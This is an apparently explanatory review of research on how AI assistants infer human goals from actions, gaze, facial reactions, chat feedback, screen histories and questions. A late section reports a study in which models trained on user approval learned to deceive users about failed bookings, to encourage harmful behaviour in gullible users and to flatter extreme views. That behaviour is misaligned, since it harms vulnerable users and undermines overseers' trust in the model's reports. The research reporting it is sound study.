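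The assistant begins with meat, which both dishes need. In the best joint solution, a person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Preparing bread might confuse the assistant, because bread goes into both dishes. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but it lets a pragmatic assistant infer that the person wants a sandwich, because anyone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. In simulations with various numbers of recipes, pairs that reasoned this way always made the right dish. Pairs in which the person acted as if alone and the assistant used IRL failed up to half the time.

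The meaning of a pause depends on when it happens. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar game in which the person wants soup but the assistant believes they want salad. The person waits at a point where someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so this time the pause shows that they want soup. A literal assistant sees the same pause and still fails to make the soup.

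Fisac and colleagues also varied β, the person's reliability, in simulations with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish.

| Person's reliability | Acts as if alone, literal assistant | Pedagogic, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never slips | 71% | 100% |

A person who slips often gains little from signalling, because the assistant can't tell a meaningful pause from a lapse.

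The two players also need to agree on what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but mathematically, pressing blue for the red one would work just as well if both players expected it. People tend to settle on whichever convention seems obvious to them, but it may not be obvious to an assistant.

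These solutions used to be hard to compute. The original method considered every possible rule for what the person would do for each recipe they might want. With three ingredients and five recipes, the person has four options per turn, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 rules, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's four options. Malik and colleagues noticed that once the assistant's plan is fixed, the person's best action for each recipe can be calculated directly, which leaves only the assistant's four options to search. In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

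### The shape the person can't ask for

Literal reading can slow the assistant down or, worse, leave the person with no way to get what they want, as in a game that Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

Two blocks are stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the assistant places the last. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

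Let b be the probability that the assistant gives to the wide shape at the start. A person acting alone who wants the wide shape has to put a block at the side. A person who wants the tall shape can place either block first, so they start at the side half the time. If the assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives:

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit, because it assumes the person never makes a mistake. Suppose b is 0.2. A block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to only one in three, so the assistant puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the assistant rules out the wide shape, puts the last block at the side, and again completes the tall shape. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible, meaning the person can't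 correct it.

They remove the ceiling by having each player reason about the other:

- At level 0, the person acts as if alone.
- At level 1, the assistant assumes a level-0 person. This is IRL.
- At level 2, the person predicts how a level-1 assistant will respond, allowing for occasional slips.
- At level 3, the assistant assumes a level-2 person.

Take b = 0.2 again, and suppose the level-1 assistant chooses by noisy rationality with a β of 1. If the first block goes at the side, this assistant puts the last one at the side 34% of the time. If the first goes on top, it puts the last one at the side 88% of the time. A level-2 person can therefore expect these scores:

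| First block | Person wants the wide shape | Person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because this makes the assistant more confident that they want the tall shape and so less likely to make a mistake. Only someone who wants the wide shape would start at the side. A level-3 assistant works this out, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the person wants the wide shape, however unlikely that seemed beforehand.

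The imagined slips are essential. If the level-2 person imagined a level-1 assistant that never slipped, both opening moves would score 0 for the wide shape and 2 for the tall one, so neither would be a better signal.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this short chain of reasoning gives the best possible result under two conditions. At level 2, no two goals can share a best opening move, and making such a move must leave the person no worse off than if the assistant had already known the goal. The blocks example meets both conditions, but the paperclips game meets neither, because it has too few opening moves (three) to give each value of θ its own, and a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send the signal.

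The assistant becomes certain only if it expects the person to choose almost perfectly. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the person, a block at the side would raise the probability of the wide shape to just 31%. β would have to be about 2.7 for the wide shape to become the more likely one. The theory also assumes that the person knows what the assistant believes at the start. This assumption doesn't matter for the blocks, because the same signals work for every b, but it could matter in other games.

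### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, object that a pragmatic assistant will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. In their example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either, but someone teaching the robot will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed.

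Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot raises that probability to two-thirds, while a pragmatic one becomes certain. If the person was only going for a walk, the pragmatic robot may have learned a rule that doesn't exist.

Both kinds of assistant can be wrong about the person, so Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse. They proved that in any game where the players share a reward, the four combinations rank as follows, allowing for ties:

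1. a pedagogic person with a pragmatic assistant
2. a pedagogic person with a literal assistant
3. a person acting as if alone with a literal assistant
4. a person acting as if alone with a pragmatic assistant

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so the first combination is at least as good as the second. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic person does at least as well as someone acting alone, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal assistant is the best partner for someone acting alone, so the third is at least as good as the fourth.

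The block game shows how much is at stake. Suppose the person wants the wide shape one time in five, the assistant knows this, and neither player slips. They complete the right shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 60% | 100% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, so it is right four times in five. The pragmatic one fails when a person who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. In this game, the pragmatic assistant does better on average only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

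To examine whether real people teach in this way, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. The researchers then used a literal and a pragmatic program to infer which colours were safe.

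As the theory predicts, the pragmatic program did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal program did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal program with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them, and the rest behaved more like people acting alone. In simulations, however, this variation lowered the pragmatic program's accuracy only to about 90%, which would still have left it ahead. People must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

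Giving the pragmatic program a mixture of the two models didn't help, although the mixture predicted people's moves much better. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at revealing goals. For example, if only one goal ever leads to an action, predicting exactly how often people take that action doesn't improve the assistant's guess about their goal.

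A pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more encouraging. Twelve people played the cooking game with a pragmatic assistant and a literal one, and the researchers told them which was which. The pragmatic assistant was only marginally more successful overall, but clearly more successful with five recipes, and ten of the twelve preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both. One said they picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either assistant. The group was small and mostly had technical backgrounds, and participants knew that one assistant was designed to treat their actions as teaching.

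Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic assistants respond more to what people do, and so give them more control, even when the assistant's model of the person is wrong. In the block game, a person who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal assistant, but gets it from the pragmatic one whenever they start at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape but got the wide one can start on top next time.

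Their evidence for this is proofs and simulations, without human participants, and it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's ranking. It does give a reason to care about something other than average success. That reason is stronger for an assistant that serves the same person every day, because the person has time to learn which actions the assistant responds to. A robot that helps a stranger once would be safer reading the stranger's actions literally. Milli and Dragan also suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

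### Helping to build a house

The games described so far have a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person can see the plan of a house and the assistant can't. Both can place and break blocks of several types on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct action scores 1 and each wrong one −1.

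A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of actions before choosing one. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and reduced the number of times the person had to place or break a block from 200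 to 158.

The program needed a realistic simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared several kinds of model with the recordings.

| Model of the person | House complete after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions for reward, with some noise | 79% | 100% |
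| Imitates the recordings | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

The first, an approximation of noisy rationality, built much faster than real people and was by far the worst of the three at predicting their actions. The researchers used the third to train the assistant. This partly avoids the dispute over literal and pragmatic reading, because the assistant learns what an action means from how people behaved, including when they had a helper.

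In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. Participants rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

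When a participant outlined the foundations, AssistanceZero dug them out. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from such corrections. Breaking one block is a small action, but it's a strong signal to an assistant that infers why the person did it.

The comparison is a little unfair because the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, although it had also trained on 10,000 simulated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots the same way by treating messages as moves in the game, which would also give a chatbot a reason to ask questions.

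### Combining instructions with actions

People usually talk while they work, and their actions can fill in what their instructions leave out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, a person asks for the red key when there are several, but only one fits what the person is on their way to do. In the second, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the plates show how many to bring.

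Their program assumes that the person has a plan for both players, carries out their own part, and mentions a few important steps of it aloud. It then combines the two kinds of evidence:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan) × P(goal, plan)

The first term on the right comes from noisy rationality. For the second, the program picks out the steps of the plan that the person might mention, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe those steps in these words. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the plans that remain plausible. It can therefore fetch a key that several goals require before it knows which goal the person has.

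Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found a problem in earlier work, where the assistant treated its own behaviour as evidence. If the assistant has stood still so far and assumes that both players are following the person's plan, it will conclude that the plan doesn't require its help and keep standing still. The program avoids this by learning only from what the person does and says.

It inferred goals more accurately and helped more effectively than programs that used only the actions or only the literal instruction. It also beat GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now well behind newer ones, and its conclusions closely matched those of human raters. The two test worlds were small, with four possible goals in one and between 6 and 12 in the other, and the researchers supplied the list of goals.

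### People who disguise what they want

Someone who knows they are being watched can also use their actions to mislead the observer. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to them and their prices.

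Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, the orange is 9 steps away and the apple is 1, and nobody makes random mistakes. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to them and charges 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If the buyer walks to the apple instead, they lose 0.5. The seller then concludes that the orange is worth no more than 9 to them and charges 4.75, its best price given that belief. The buyer gains 4.75 from buying the orange, for a total of 4.25.

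A seller that expects this trick stops learning from the buyer's choice when one fruit is very close, and charges the same price for both. Even a more sophisticated buyer can do little about that. Alon and colleagues modelled these levels of suspicion in much the same way as Lazarski and Fisac modelled levels of cooperation, but got the opposite result because the seller uses what it learns to profit at the buyer's expense. All the buyers and sellers were simulated, so the experiment shows when disguise would benefit a buyer but doesn't measure how often people use it.

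In an assistance game, the person has no reason to disguise anything, since both players receive the same reward. But people act on what they believe about the assistant, so someone who suspects that it passes their habits on to a shop or an employer has the same motive for disguise as the buyer, even if the suspicion is mistaken. A pragmatic assistant would be especially easy to fool, because it would interpret the false signal as an attempt to teach it. Suspicion on the assistant's side can also do harm. In related simulations, Alon and colleagues found that players who wrongly expected tricks stopped trusting each other and earned less.

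## Cues people give without meaning to

People also reveal what they want without trying to. They glance at the salt, wince when a robot bumps a chair, or delete the same sentence three times. This evidence is plentiful and takes them no effort to give. But people don't choose these cues with an observer in mind, so the cues may be hard to interpret. The assistant has to work out what caused a cue before it can learn from it.

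### Gaze

People usually look at things before they pick them up, so their gaze can reveal a goal earlier than a reach does. But they also look at many things they don't want. *MIDAS* (2022), a study of predicting actions from eye movements, uses the term "Midas Touch" problem for the difficulty of telling which looks signal a goal. The problem is worst in ordinary rooms because they are full of objects.

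Context can narrow down what a cue might mean. Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Intent at a Glance*, built a robot arm that people control with their eyes, partly to help those who can't easily use a joystick. The person wears glasses that track their gaze. When their gaze rests on one small area for at least two seconds, the program puts a numbered dot there in an image from the robot's camera. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then names the objects near the dots and infers what the person wants done with them. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot has to open the microwave first, even though they looked at it second.

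The best of five models identified the intended task in 94% of 30 scenes staged in a lab. In 45 everyday scenes, where it chose from a list of ten instructions, it was right 73% of the time. None of the models was trained for these tasks, which is the main advance over older gaze systems. Participants took less than half as long as with a control panel that they also operated by eye, but they preferred the panel because it gave them a greater sense of control.

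Someone who stares at a plant for two seconds so that a robot will fetch it is giving a deliberate signal. The robot arm partly avoids the Midas Touch problem by asking people to look at things on purpose. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes GazeNoter, a note-taking tool that makes the signal explicit by having wearers select keywords with their gaze and confirm with a ring. In two studies with 12 people each, participants rated it well for recording what they had intended.

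Other recent systems use gaze that people don't intend as a signal to a machine. The system in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) sends a model video of what the wearer sees, with a red dot where they are looking and an enlarged picture of that spot, and offers help afterwards. *GazeMind* (2026) uses eye movements to estimate how hard the wearer is concentrating, so that an assistant can hold back notifications. This requires less evidence, because the assistant only needs to know whether the wearer is busy. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), another survey, treats deciding when to help as a separate problem from inferring what the wearer needs, and recommends letting wearers adjust or reject what the glasses do unprompted.

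### Facial reactions

A face can show whether a person likes what the assistant has just done. To learn to read these reactions, a program needs recordings of faces paired with what those people actually wanted. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) obtained such recordings by paying people according to how well a machine did.

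Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay rose with its score, so the researchers knew which events participants would welcome. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask anyone to teach the taxi.

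Six of the researchers first tried reading the faces themselves. They watched the recordings with the three kinds of object disguised as coloured shapes, and ranked the objects by how viewers reacted. Five did better than chance on average, but only one's result was statistically significant. The faces evidently contained useful information, but even people found it hard to extract.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the movements of each viewer's face and head around the time of each event. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance in new recordings of the same viewers. In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimate of what each object was worth. It outscored a taxi driving at random in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring the right behaviour. The network also ranked eight attempts by a robot to sort cans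 for recycling. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, but this was averaged over the participants, and an assistant at home would have only one person's face to read.

It would also have to consider far more possible causes. These participants sat in an isolated room with money at stake and nothing else to watch. In a kitchen, a frown may be about the assistant, the task or a message on the person's phone. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people may react late or in anticipation.

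Suppose a robot has put a plate away and is equally likely to have chosen the right or the wrong cupboard. The wrong cupboard makes the person frown half the time, and the person frowns about something else 10% of the time. A frown then raises the probability that the cupboard was wrong to 85%. If the person is reading upsetting emails and frowns about them 40% of the time, the same frown raises it only to 64%. A robot that doesn't know about the emails will be too confident that it chose the wrong cupboard.

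Timing can help link a cue to its cause, and the network used it by processing only a short window around each event. Cui and colleagues suggest adding gaze, which would also help, since someone who frowns at a phone is probably not frowning about a plate.

### Pushes and pauses

It is much clearer what a push on a robot's arm is about. Engineers have usually treated pushes as disturbances, so the robot gives way and returns to its original path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push because the robot is doing the task wrong. Their robot treats each push as evidence of what the person wants and updates its estimate during the task. This improved its performance and made people more satisfied with it.

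Even when the cause is clear, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it is carrying a cup of coffee too high and the person pushes the arm down, which also moves the cup towards a laptop. A robot that learns from every effect of the push will conclude that the person wants the cup lower and closer to the laptop. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and found that reducing it made the robot learn more efficiently. The robot can reduce it by assuming that each push is meant to correct only one thing. It can also interpret several pushes together, as *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) does, because a second push may be meant to undo a side effect of the first.

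Hesitation is harder to interpret. Someone who stops typing may be stuck, thinking or away from the keyboard, so the assistant has to consider what happened before and after the pause. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches a person's screen. It can infer that someone is struggling with a collaborator's comments on a paper when they keep abandoning edits and then start reading related research. It also worked out which video-game characters interested one participant from the points where he paused and replayed streams. These examples are promising, but they don't show how often a pause means what it seems to.

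### Complaints and silence in chat logs

People talking to a chatbot leave similar evidence in writing. They rephrase a request, point out a mistake, or ask for something the answer left out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies this feedback in two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations.

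The researchers labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations. In 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, the person's second message contained feedback. But *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found that 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise.

The samples differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing information as negative feedback. Someone who asks "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" may be complaining about the plot, or may have thought of labels only after seeing it. If it is a complaint, the assistant should have labelled the axis without being asked.

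Silence is even weaker evidence. A person who moves on to a new subject may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed a mistake. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, and people complain about 30% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Silence then raises the probability that an answer was good only from 80% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people praise a chatbot for answering something it should have refused. Similarly, *WildReward* reports complaints about correct refusals. Such praise and complaints show what the person wanted at that moment, but they are poor evidence of how good the answer was.

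Detecting feedback automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback in whole conversations, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. A current model would probably do better, but even the two researchers who labelled the same conversations by hand sometimes disagreed with each other.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve other models. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, with or without showing it the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Including the complaint improved scores on short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, more detailed questions in all four. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. An assistant could make the same mistake with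 someone who has already said exactly what they want.

### Screens and histories

A computer screen shows much more of a person's life than a conversation does. The program built by Shaikh and colleagues turns screenshots, emails and notifications into plain statements about the person, for example that they need to rent a suit for a friend's wedding. A language model gives each statement a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the program finds related statements and revises them.

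In the first test, 18 people each gave the program 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those it had rated with the highest confidence. Simpler versions that couldn't look up earlier statements were right almost as often, at 73% and 74%, but the full program's confidence ratings were a better guide to which statements might be wrong.

In the second test, the program watched five people's screens for five days and offered help from the second day. The participants judged 79% of its statements accurate and rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. It worked out one person's budget, destination and roommate for a house move, then planned the move. Its confidence scores were less useful here. Their average squared error was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a 50% chance, mostly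 because it gave true statements too little confidence.

Some of the program's mistakes came from attributing evidence to the wrong cause. An email may reflect the sender's interests more than the recipient's, but when one person received a phishing email, the program recorded the scammer's subject as that person's interest, with fairly high confidence.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to infer why people do things as well as what they do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to do their homework may want to learn the subject but have too many commitments. The program describes what a person does each day, groups observations that repeat or conflict, and suggests a motive for each group. It then groups these daily conclusions to find lasting motives. One observation can support several conclusions. Doing small administrative tasks might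 suggest that a person takes on too much if they also volunteer for extra work, or that they are procrastinating if they have more important work unfinished.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They rated statements from this program and from Shaikh and colleagues' program on a scale from −3 to 3, giving 174 ratings in all.

| | Motives (Zhao and colleagues) | Observations (Shaikh and colleagues' program) |
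|---|---|---|
| Reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule one out. One person said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. This is encouraging, though people can also find a statement striking because it is flattering or too vague to be wrong.

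A second study tested whether knowing the motive leads to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an assistant proposed for 35 of their tasks. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For someone writing a report, the assistant that inferred motives proposed splitting the work into small steps with breaks, because the person tended to switch to social media when unsure what to do next. The assistant that used only the task proposed an outline.

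The program was least reliable at assessing whether a motive was good for the person. It classified one participant's cooking with friends as harmfully conflicting with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. Another participant had recorded her screen during spring break, so she didn't recognise herself in the program's description.

A longer history should help with that, but the assistant has to know which parts are relevant. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to decide when to consult a person's history. If the current situation seems clear, the model guesses the person's intent directly. Otherwise it lists possible intents and searches for past occasions when the same person seemed to want something similar. They rewarded the model more for using the history successfully in cases it usually got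 wrong.

The researchers tested the program on highlights that 23 readers made in articles, lines from scripted dialogues, and posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It had to choose among 7 to 30 possible intents. The table shows how often the best version was right.

| What it had to infer | Never uses history | Always uses history | Decides each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a reader highlighted a passage | 49% | 45% | 51% |
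| What a character meant by a line | 67% | 67% | 70% |
| Why someone wrote a post | 76% | 77% | 80% |

The program did worse on highlights when it always used past records. In one case, a reader wanted a definition of a technical term, but an old highlight of almost the same term led the program to guess that they wanted the term's history. When the program could decide whether to look at past records, it did so for only 12% of highlights, compared with 45% of posts. If it had always known when to look, it would have been right 58%, 76% and 86% of the time. Even these figures depend on people having labelled the past records with the correct intent, and an assistant in someone's home wouldn't have those labels.

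### Training a system to produce good cues

An assistant can use approval in two quite different ways:

- **learning from cues:** choose the action a that maximises E[R(a) | cues]
- **training on cues:** choose the action a that maximises P(approval | a)

Here R is the person's reward function, and E means the average over what the assistant thinks the person might want. The two rules agree if people approve of an action only when it gives them what they want. They differ when the assistant can win approval some other way. For example, if the person frowns about a broken plate, an assistant following the first rule has a reason to handle plates more carefully, but one following the second could do just as well by hiding the pieces.

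*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used real conversations to teach a chatbot which messages to prefer, and the choice of cue mattered a great deal. Favouring messages that kept people talking tended to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because people reply when provoked. Favouring messages that drew joyful replies as well as long conversations cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

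Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the training goes further. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate its users. The simulated users rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. Over several rounds, training made the model more likely to give answers like those rated thumbs up and less likely to give answers like those rated thumbs down. The experiments used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

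| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The person tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
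| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users could be won over like this. In the first setting, the researchers then made only 2% susceptible, describing these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when those users weren't directly described as gullible.

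A simple calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose encouragement gains one point of approval from a susceptible person and loses one from anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per person by encouraging everyone, so it learns not to. A model that can tell them apart gains an average of 0.02 by encouraging only the susceptible people. Recognising what kind of person it is talking to makes an assistant helpful, but also lets it single out susceptible people in this way.

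Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and the safety examples improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully.

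The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what these users would approve of. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The results therefore show what this kind of training can teach a model if some people respond in these ways, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues also warn that a person could accidentally train their own assistant like this through its memory of them. The harmful behaviour would then appear only with that person, so a general test would be unlikely to find it.

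### Privacy and consent

An assistant that sees more of a person's activity can better tell what a cue is about, but it also intrudes more on privacy. Shaikh and colleagues built a filter that uses the information the program already has about a person to predict what they would want kept private. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised that the program named their friends. Those friends hadn't agreed to take part, and neither had the roommate whose messages helped to plan the house move.

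In the screen study, one participant objected that the program stored conclusions about sensitive topics. Its filter had allowed this on the grounds that she discussed these topics with other people. She thought the filter should be stricter than her own behaviour implied, and that people should be able to check it. Another participant said that without knowing and trusting the researcher, "I would never install this thing." The program used open models running on the researchers' own servers, which an ordinary product might not offer.

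Accurate conclusions can be unwelcome too. Participants agreed with statements that they were unhappy at work or struggling to fix bugs, but one found such statements judgmental. Another felt validated by a remark about her stress. Zhao and colleagues call the discomfort these conclusions can cause "being perceived" and suggest that an assistant should learn when not to share them.

Keeping people's consent is harder than getting it in the first place. Some participants in the screen study forgot that the program was running, and two of the five wanted to keep it afterwards despite their early worries. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission and use them to make the messages more persuasive. They add that people who know a machine is adapting to their faces may change their expressions to influence it.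 If an assistant is open about how it uses unintended cues, people may therefore start giving some of them deliberately. Those cues would be less spontaneous, but people would have some control over what the assistant learns. One participant in the screen study wanted more control and suggested that the program check its less certain conclusions with the person first.

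## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

An assistant can learn things by checking its guesses with the person that it could not learn by watching alone. It can ask about any situation it thinks of, including ones that haven't come up. For example, a woman who walks home by way of the bakery may be glad to get home or sorry to leave the bakery, and her walk fits both explanations equally well. The assistant could find out which is right by asking "If the bakery put tables out, would you stay?" without waiting for the tables to appear.

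Questions help only if people mostly mean what they say, and answering them takes time and attention. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and the longest layover the person would accept. No model, however capable, can work these out from the request. But someone asked about every detail might prefer to book the flight themselves.

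### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out how to weigh these costs in the 1960s. The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do after learning something than before. Dong and colleagues write it for a question q as:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b), added up over every possible answer y

- b is what the assistant currently believes about the person's wants, and b_y is what it would believe after hearing the answer y.
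- V(b) is the score it expects from the best action available, given those beliefs.
- P(y | q) is how likely it thinks each answer is.

The assistant should ask if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. If its beliefs are sound, this benefit can't be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The benefit is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

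Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the right one is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant acts now, it chooses the more likely reading, and its expected score is 0.7. A truthful answer would let it score 1, so the value of information is 0.3. If the question places a burden of 0.05 on the person, asking first yields 0.95, which is more than 0.7, so the assistant should ask.

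Now suppose the person can correct a mistake, and each correction lowers the score by 0.1. Acting first then scores 1 seven times in ten and 0.9 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.97. This beats asking because it bothers the person only when the guess is wrong, instead of every time. Acting first remains better unless a correction lowers the score by more than about 0.17.

If the mistake is irreversible and costs 5, acting yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Asking still yields 0.95.

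| If the guess is wrong | Act now | Ask first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gained | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Person corrects it at a cost of 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 5 lost for good | −0.80 | 0.95 | 1.80 |

The assistant is equally unsure in all three cases, but a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. Playing the wrong song by a band Tim likes belongs in the second row, and waking his boss belongs in the third.

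### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Many assistants follow a simpler rule and ask questions until they are confident enough. A related rule picks the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each reading. In the example it is 0.88 bits, and a truthful answer reduces it to zero. The information gain is therefore 0.88 bits in every row of the table, so this rule gives the song and the phone call the same score.

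It also can't tell which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with planning tasks in which a person knows facts missing from the records. In one task, a factory has to blend ingredients into sweets, and the prices of glucose syrup and maltose have both gone up. An assistant that knew everything except the new syrup price would expect a profit of $3,250 instead of $2,800, but would still choose the best blend. An assistant that missed only the new maltose price would choose the wrong blend, so the maltose price is the one to ask about.

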